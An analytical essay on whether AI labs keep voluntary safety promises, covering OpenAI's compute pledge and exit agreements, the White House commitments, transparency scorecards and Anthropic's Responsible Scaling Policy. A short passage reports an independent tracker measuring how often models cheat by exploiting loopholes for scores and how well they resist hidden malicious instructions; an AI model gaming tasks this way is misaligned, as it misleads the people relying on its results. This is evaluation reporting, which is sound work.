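OpenAI has never conceded a breach. In July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman whether the company would honour the promise and what steps it was taking to do so. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. In its letter, OpenAI maintained that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team.

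OpenAI had a point, because it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for "superintelligence alignment", and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on ChatGPT's safety, misuse and bias. In the letter, the purpose became "AI safety", a category broad enough to include much that OpenAI would have done anyway.

OpenAI earned some credit just by restating the promise. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* took the restatement as a sign that the company was keeping its promises, and reported that it would allocate "up to 20%" of its computing resources to safety. OpenAI's letter had promised at least 20 percent of the older, smaller stock of computing power.

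OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of its computing power that goes to safety research since then. The nearest figure, from August 2026, is for the extra computing power OpenAI uses to monitor its models more closely, as reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The match with the earlier 20 percent is a coincidence. Monitoring might count as "AI safety" under the 2024 wording, but the figure measures overhead from running and training models, not how much research OpenAI does on systems smarter than people.

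Outsiders have also tried to estimate safety effort from labs' publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles into safety and other topics. The results depend partly on where each lab posts its work, since a company blog and an index of papers contain different things. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much computing power went to safety, because one paper may need a thousand times as much as another.

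### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, the equity he was prepared to lose made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. The following month, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", or even to acknowledge that the ban existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

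Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Days later, Vox obtained documents showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, as Gizmodo reported. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes more of Vox's findings. OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign, although their original contracts allowed 60. When employees objected to the threat to cancel their equity, the company threatened instead to exclude them from tender offers, sales it occasionally arranges so that staff can sell their equity. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February, but its chief operating officer signed papers with the old language as late as 29 April.

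On 23 May, six days after Piper's first report, OpenAI promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses from its exit paperwork and to release former employees from the ban "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also told them it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised.

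OpenAI's releases from non-disparagement agreements were less uniform than its announcement suggests. Several people who had received messages from OpenAI replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that tried to establish who was still bound. OpenAI told one who had left before it began granting equity that it "is releasing you" from the clause. It emailed others that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because a company's intentions can change. One recipient pointed out that the original contract required both parties to sign any modification, so the legal effect of an email was unclear.

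It was also hard for the public to tell who had been released from a non-disparagement agreement. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed these agreements, and at first found only five who had publicly reported their release. One former employee hesitated to say anything because OpenAI's email to him lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. He asked OpenAI for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed.

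Piper gave better evidence in the comments. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the reversal later told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed that they had been released too. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but in every case she knew of they could get a release by asking. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she had not heard from anyone whom OpenAI had refused to release, and she thought that anyone it had refused would probably have contacted her.

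Her reasoning works well for a large breach but badly for a small one. Suppose OpenAI had quietly left out 100 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of telling a reporter. The chance that at least one would talk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With only five people, it would be about 5 percent. The post expressed concern about a small breach because some former employees had gone on to work in AI policy or to test models for danger, and few of them had said whether they were free to criticise OpenAI.

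After the reversal, OpenAI also kept other means of discouraging criticism. Mutual non-disparagement agreements stayed in force, and Piper thought they probably covered the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. When the senators asked whether OpenAI would give up its power to exclude critics from tender offers, it did not answer the question and said instead that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also remained, and one former employee considered them a bigger obstacle than the non-disparagement clause because they cover anything a person saw inside the company. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for a copy of the updated agreements.

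OpenAI's example in reversing its policy may have had little influence on Anthropic's later promise not to let non-disparagement clauses silence safety concerns. The scandal gave every lab a reason to review its contracts, and critics such as Stein-Perlman were asking for such promises anyway.

### Checking, cost and pressure

Members of the Superalignment team could check the first promise to some extent, because they knew their quarterly budget and knew that the company was refusing their requests. But they had no agreed measure to compare the budget with, and they could not safely complain in public. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. The exit agreements that OpenAI withdrew in May 2024 had therefore helped to hide how far it was keeping its computing promise. In the earlier calculation, they lowered *p*, the chance of detection,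 for every claim the company made about itself. Withdrawing them should have raised *p* again, at least for criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

The Superalignment team's experience also counts against the idea that staff can use a published commitment to win arguments inside a company. OpenAI gave the team about as prominent a commitment as a lab could, with a number in it, and the team still lost most of the arguments. The promise allowed anything from 1 unit to 20 in the first year, so it was not much use in arguing over budgets, though the team might have received even less without it.

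Much of the difference also comes from how much each promise required OpenAI to give up. It released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements by email. If OpenAI never intended to take anyone's equity, it gave up little beyond a threat, and one signatory had received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable anyway. But chips assigned to the Superalignment team could not be used to train or run the products that funded the company.

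Cost is a weaker explanation for what has happened since. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, by the end of 2025 OpenAI could have provided the full 20 units within a single year using little more than 1 percent of its capacity. It may have done so, but it has not published a figure, and it would have little to lose by publishing one unless the figure is embarrassing.

Public pressure probably determined when OpenAI gave way on the exit agreements. By its own account, the company had known about the problem since February, and it acted within a week of Piper's report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes a meeting, held the day before the releases went out, at which staff questioned Altman and other executives about the contract.

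Pressure alone doesn't explain why OpenAI treated the two promises differently. Kahn's report appeared in the same week as the leaked documents, and the senators raised both subjects in one letter. Yet OpenAI could point to releases it had sent on non-disparagement, while it only restated its promise on computing power. The pressure was still unequal, because the exit agreements threatened the savings of hundreds of current and former employees, while the computing promise directly affected a team of about 25.

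Public announcements may also do more to secure a single act than a continuing practice. OpenAI largely kept its promise to release people from non-disparagement agreements by sending the releases, which left it little time to change its mind. The computing promise depended on managers making the same choice every quarter for four years, while other teams competed for the same chips.

These two cases can't show whether a promise is more likely to be kept because it is easy to check or because it is cheap, since the promise that was easy to check was also cheap. A better test would be an expensive promise that outsiders could verify. OpenAI could have made one in 2023 by promising the team a stated number of chip-hours each year, defining which research counted, and letting an auditor publish the total every July.

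## The 2023 White House commitments and public safety reports

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research and joined six other companies in making eight promises to the White House. Outsiders can check some of these eight promises far more easily than others. They can see whether a company has published a safety report on a new model, but very few can see how well it guards that model against theft.

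### What the companies promised

OpenAI published the full text when it signed. In brief, the companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangers, with help from outside experts, in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need in order to run a copy) from hackers and disloyal staff;
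4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
6. publish a report on each significant new model;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House recruited the companies in each round, so the order of signing doesn't show that later signers copied earlier ones.

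The July promises that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover nearly every major model since. If it means the day of release, a company that always trails the leader slightly would never have to test or report on anything. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Suppose the best model in the industry rates 100 on some measure of ability, and a company replaces its own model, rated 70, with one rated 90. The September wording covers the new model, but the July wording does not if "current" means the day of release.

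A company that promises outside testing can also still release a model that does badly in the tests. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text of the commitment doesn't make clear whether outside experts must see the final version.

Nobody was responsible for enforcing the eight promises. Quartz noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear how they would be enforced, or how the White House had chosen the seven companies. But the companies got some credit immediately. President Biden called their commitments "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found a similar problem with the AI Elections Accord, another voluntary agreement. Because the accord did not require progress reports, companies could gain goodwill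 by signing it without accounting for what they did next.

### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their original wording. One was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse of its products. Only Google and Inflection earned this point, which required a company to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

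Wang and colleagues scored each of the 16 companies only on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 363, or about 76 percent. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so the answers depended a good deal on judgement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as the one to protect children. The whole team discussed the disputed answers and settled on a final score for each.

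The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with 4, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent. This overstates how well they did, because several do not make audio or image models and received their points because they had nothing to mark. The eight companies that do make these models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other promise.

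The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 23 percent. The paper's abstract gives 17 percent, with Palantir scored at zero instead of full marks. Some secrecy about defences is justified, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so other companies could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

The 16 companies averaged 64 percent for public reporting, helped by two points that nearly all of them earned. All 16 earned a point for describing what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to advertise, and 15 earned one for listing uses they consider inappropriate. Only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Of these, Google got no credit for reporting the adversarial tests it used to decide whether a model was fit to release, and OpenAI got none for reporting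 its models' limitations. Only Anthropic earned all seven points for public reporting.

These scores miss promises that companies kept in private. They can also give a company full marks for something it does badly. OpenAI got full marks for testing its models, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper. OpenAI also earned the point for advancing safety research. Its Superalignment team's complaints about computing power could not have lost it that point, because they reached the public through the press.

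Yes-or-no scoring also hides differences in quality. Stein-Perlman told Transformer in 2024 that Google, Microsoft and Meta all had reward programmes that technically satisfied the fourth promise. But the programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft full marks on that promise because they chose to award points for steps that met a minimum standard and not to deduct any for contradictory behaviour.

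The companies' own accounts are a poor substitute for such scores. Salesforce took credit for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but did not say that its programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, though Wang and colleagues treated these as separate duties. In MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, described the companies as "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

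### Whether the promises changed anything

For that article, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done in the year since signing. Six replied that they had done more testing and more work on marking AI-generated content. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the replies and later worked on the study with Wang, said it was unclear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have taken these measures anyway.

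The scores suggest that many companies would have followed these practices without the commitments. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Two extra months can hardly explain a 24-point gap when both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the scores reflect which companies the White House approached first more than what the promises achieved.

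Some of the companies must also have been planning one measure before they signed. The commitments included setting up or joining a forum for sharing safety practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement, as Ee and O'Brien recount. The four companies may have planned it because they knew the promise was coming, in which case the White House deserves some of the credit, or they may have wanted a forum regardless.

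The studies of Responsible Care could compare members with non-members over time, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, once. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a crude comparison, because it grades four companies that signed the White House commitments and five that did not. The four signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind through its parent, and Meta) hold the top four places. But four of the other five are Chinese or French companies that the White House had less reason to approach, and the fifth, xAI, was new in July 2023. These differences could easily produce the same ranking even if the commitments had no effect.

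### Safety reports for new models

The sixth promise is the easiest to check. The companies committed to publishing a report for every significant public release within scope. Each report should cover the model's limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, the results of adversarial testing, and safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

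Frontier labs usually do this in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that is published with the model, or in a shorter document called a model card. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, so the promise did not start the practice, though it may have helped it spread or last.

By the end of 2024, the practice of reporting safety evaluations had not spread far. The five companies credited with it were all in the first group of signatories, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. None of the nine companies that signed later received credit. This fits the idea that labs copy their closest competitors, but these five also had the most advanced models to report on and faced the same questions from governments.

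Google and Meta, two of the five, became less forthcoming in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March, before publishing a safety report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes Google as significantly late with both the model card and the technical report, and adds that British lawmakers questioned the company's conduct in light of its public commitments. Google said that the first version was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. It published one in April. Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

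It is hard to say whether Google broke its promise to the White House. The promise covers "all new significant model public releases" within scope, but it doesn't specify whether an experimental release counts, and it sets no deadline. Google's reading is possible, but it would let any lab postpone a report by relabeling the release. The delay matters because a report published weeks after the model comes too late to help outsiders warn the model's first users or object to its release.

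OpenAI's two promises did not show whether labs are more likely to keep a promise that outsiders can check. The Gemini case suggests that outside checking is not enough by itself to make a lab keep its promise. Anyone can notice a missing report, so *p*, the chance of detection in the earlier calculation, is close to 1. The penalty *F* was evidently too small to make Google publish on time. Google was criticised, but the Future of Life Institute raised Google DeepMind's grade from 1.76 in July 2025 (*AI Safety Index*, 2025) to 2.01 a year later, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The grades cover much besides reports, so the increase may have come from other areas.

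OpenAI was still publishing system cards in late 2026. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz promised a separate post on the card for OpenAI's new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Commentary like his makes these long technical documents useful to people who don't read them.

Disclosure remains very uneven across the industry. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded companies on information sharing, which includes published specifications and incident reports. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. Gaps in testing are just as important. The institute found no data from xAI on whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure linking a dangerous result to a release decision.

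The reports that do exist are hard to verify. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies test their main models extensively but often give outsiders too little detail to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies in the study adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may do well by remembering the answers, so a good result on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests may reveal little about how it would respond to new ones.

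### What the graders reward

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Many of the questions have little to do with safety, such as how much energy a company used to train a model or how it pays the people who produce its data. The average score has risen and fallen, but the method has also changed.

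| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Questions | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public material found by the researchers | Original set | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted, including new disclosures | Original set | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; researchers gathered the rest | Revised set, stricter in places | 41 | 95 |

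The rise in 2024 was partly because companies were asked for information that nobody had requested before. Several, for example, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions.

The 2025 fall in the average score also overstates the decline among companies already in the index. Four companies entered for the first time: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop from 58. Stricter questions explain some of the rest. But the researchers also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose, and Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is too large for a few harder questions to explain.

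A lab's ranking depends heavily on the assessment. OpenAI came first of 16 companies on the White House commitments, but in the 2025 Transparency Index it came fifth of the six companies scored in every edition, ahead of only Meta. Wang and colleagues modelled their method for scoring the commitments on the index, and Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both. The results differ mainly because the two assessments used different questions.

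The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, bases its grades of AI companies on expert opinion. For its 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators that they could weight as they saw fit. When the institute averaged their grades, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

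Some of the indicators measure how much a company agrees or cooperates with its critics. One is whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent for their concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download and modify their models, even though customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but the reviewers marked Mistral down for having no full safety plan, which it could publish alongside its models.

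Broad grades also make it easy for a lab to abandon a particular promise. In the 2026 edition, reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development. Anthropic still got a C+, as in the previous edition, and Meta's grade went up. Perhaps both had improved enough in other areas to deserve these grades, but a reader who saw only the overall grades would not know that the pledges had changed.

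Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch was a third source of grades until he stopped maintaining it in September 2025. A site that depends on one person can close when that person stops working on it, and its scores become less useful as labs release new models.

All of these graders rely mostly on what companies disclose. A newer approach is to test the models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that does this, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time. But two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

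Such tests catch some failures that a company might leave out of its own report. They can't show whether the company protects its weights or listens to its safety staff, so they complement the scorecards more than replace them. Gray Swan also works with Nvidia on safety tests while grading Nvidia's models. It says that it funds its public evaluations independently, and one of Nvidia's models ranked last at resisting hidden instructions.

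### Who responds to the grades

Future of Life Institute (2026) says it aims to create "reputational pressure" to offset the commercial incentive to neglect safety. This can work only if someone whose opinion matters to a company cares about the grade it receives.

Companies responded to some extent to the 2024 Transparency Index, disclosing new information and setting up internal procedures for producing their reports. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74 percent to 30 percent. Anthropic, which leads the Future of Life Institute's ranking, was among the companies that did not submit one, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

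Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half had answered it, after little or no interest at first. That may be right, but he has an interest in the index mattering, and participation has since levelled off. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine for the 2026 edition.

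The three highest scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may insist on knowing more about what they buy, or these companies may have less to hide. This is some indirect evidence that customers demand information, but it doesn't show that any customer looked at the scores.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of that index, while IBM came top with a score of 95. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one. If customers or investors rewarded the most transparent lab, at least one of the five would have had a reason to aim for the top. Investors gave members of Responsible Care no special credit either.

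None of this shows that a customer changed supplier, an employee changed jobs or an investor sold shares because of a safety grade. Experience with an older index suggests that other readers may matter more. Since 2015, Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on how well they respect users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the index's 2018 edition, based on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. The study found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information to use against companies. If AI scorecards work in the same way, labs will come under pressure only when journalists, legislators or activists use their grades.

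Researchers could soon test whether safety grades affect investors. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so they can check whether its share price moves when a new grade comes out, much as Barnett and King studied the share prices of chemical firms after accidents. Google and Meta were already public, but both earn so much from advertising that any effect of an AI safety grade would be hard to detect.

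## Published plans for dangerous capabilities, 2023 to 2026

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to test their models for dangers, but the commitments did not specify what to do if a test found one. Frontier safety frameworks are meant to fill that gap. In a framework, a lab names a capability that would make a model much more dangerous (the threshold), explains how it will test for that capability, lists the safeguards it would need if a model reached the threshold, and states what it will do if those safeguards aren't ready.

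### One threshold from start to finish

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic applies it only to AI research, partly because rapid progress there could very quickly bring on all the other dangers the policy covers.

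Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", in which AI improves twice as fast as it would without much help from AI. For this case, it must also be plausible that automation, as opposed to extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. As an example of doubling, if a lab's training compute and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year, its effective scale grows ninefold. At twice the pace, the lab would make two years' progress in one, and its effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

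METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

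People who had seen the private data still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not. After METR's longer investigation, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

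On 10 November Anthropic wrote in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, it had judged that that model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an acceleration it expects. This is sensible, since benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going some months ago. But outsiders can't assess Anthropic's forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

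Anthropic plans to do five things at this threshold:

1. carry out ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
2. log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
3. systematically assess its models' behaviour and goals, partly by studying how they work inside;
4. get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them;
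5. publish its progress on all of this, with at least one outside review.

By October, Anthropic said, it had already achieved the fourth for its safeguards against biological weapons.

Anthropic also thinks every frontier lab should be able to argue strongly that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The lab should be able to argue just as strongly that nobody could use or steal the model to cause one, including a team backed by a leading state or an insider such as the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. It promises to work on security, but only recommends that labs have security good enough for the danger.

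If the safeguards aren't ready, the policy requires Anthropic to delay in only two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, and then it must delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it falls behind competitors that can all show that they have contained the risk. Neither condition looks likely to hold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in November that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run, but described it as voluntary.

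The duties to delay apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the research threshold. In November it concluded that it had met the threshold, but it did not name a model that had crossed it. A strict reader could therefore say that nothing has yet triggered either the duties to delay or the outside review that Anthropic promised for heavily redacted reports on such models.

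### How the plans spread

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by February 2025 most of the leading American labs had one.

| Date | Framework | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in a trial version | The UK had asked labs to publish safety policies before its November summit |
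| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | The Seoul summit opened four days later |
| February 2025 | Frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft, and a draft from xAI | The deadline agreed in Seoul was the Paris summit that month |

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had expected the announcement of its policy to encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. It also claims to have helped push OpenAI and Google DeepMind towards similar frameworks, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026).

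The documents resemble one another. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the 2025 versions, describes them as having similar "bones". Anthropic had "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind had "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI had "High" and "Critical" risk in the categories it tracked. All three covered biological and chemical weapons.

The similarity of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies to Anthropic's is weak evidence of copying, because METR was recommending the same design to the whole industry. The British government also gave labs a reason to write down their policies in autumn 2023. In its reply to the government that October, OpenAI described a "risk-informed development policy" that it was already working on. Anthropic's example may have influenced that work or made it seem more urgent, but OpenAI already had work to build on when Anthropic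 announced its policy.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more specific account of how imitation works. When one of Anthropic's responsible practices attracts a recruit, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, giving rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits. Amodei doesn't claim that frameworks spread this way, and only the rival companies know how much the recruits influenced them. His claim is worth testing because it suggests that a safety announcement can improve a lab's standing with the engineers it wants to hire, even if customers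 ignore it.

The government deadline better explains why companies published frameworks in February 2025. Sixteen companies had agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, and several published theirs within days of it. If they had been reacting mainly to Anthropic, they would have had no reason to wait 17 months and then all finish at once. METR and Anthropic probably still supplied much of the frameworks' design.

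Not every company produced a framework by the deadline. Mistral signed in Seoul but still had no full safety plan in 2026. The frameworks also didn't have to be demanding. In Seoul the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that comes close to one can raise it and still claim to have kept its commitment.

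### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge went further than most, at least as people first understood it. In 2023, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. This condition concerned only Anthropic's own readiness. The pledge remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* contrasts the 2023 wording with the company's 2026 policy.

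In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had warned it might drop key commitments because of competitors, but people who relied on the policy in its first year had read a much narrower warning.

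Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has promised to pause when its safeguards are inadequate only if it has a significant lead or its serious competitors have contained the risk. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would resume once it had the necessary safeguards. A pause that depends on a lead may now also end because a competitor has caught up, even if Anthropic's safeguards have not improved.

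Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the public's safety depends on every developer. If one lab pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the company argues, the least careful labs set the pace, and the lab that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. TuttoTech reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same argument to the press.

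Anthropic also found that its thresholds did not work as clear red lines. In biology, for example, the available tests could neither rule out a serious risk nor demonstrate one. The company had hoped that clear thresholds would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but its thresholds were too unclear for that. By 2026 a strict federal law also looked unlikely in the near term. In a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

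The argument about competition is reasonable but incomplete. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the lab that adopts a measure alone gets the worst outcome, and here the public might be no safer either. But Anthropic gave up the pledge while acknowledging in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab pauses and reckless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". Competition was also easy to foresee in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already building similar models, and a promise to pause was valuable mainly because rivals might not do the same.

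Critics objected most to the effect on people who had believed the pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to that. If his memory is accurate, some employees also misunderstood how binding the policy was.

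In his companion post, *A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz reports that some observers concluded that no lab's safety commitment was worth anything, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presented the change as one sign that AI companies were relaxing their safeguards in a race to be first.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

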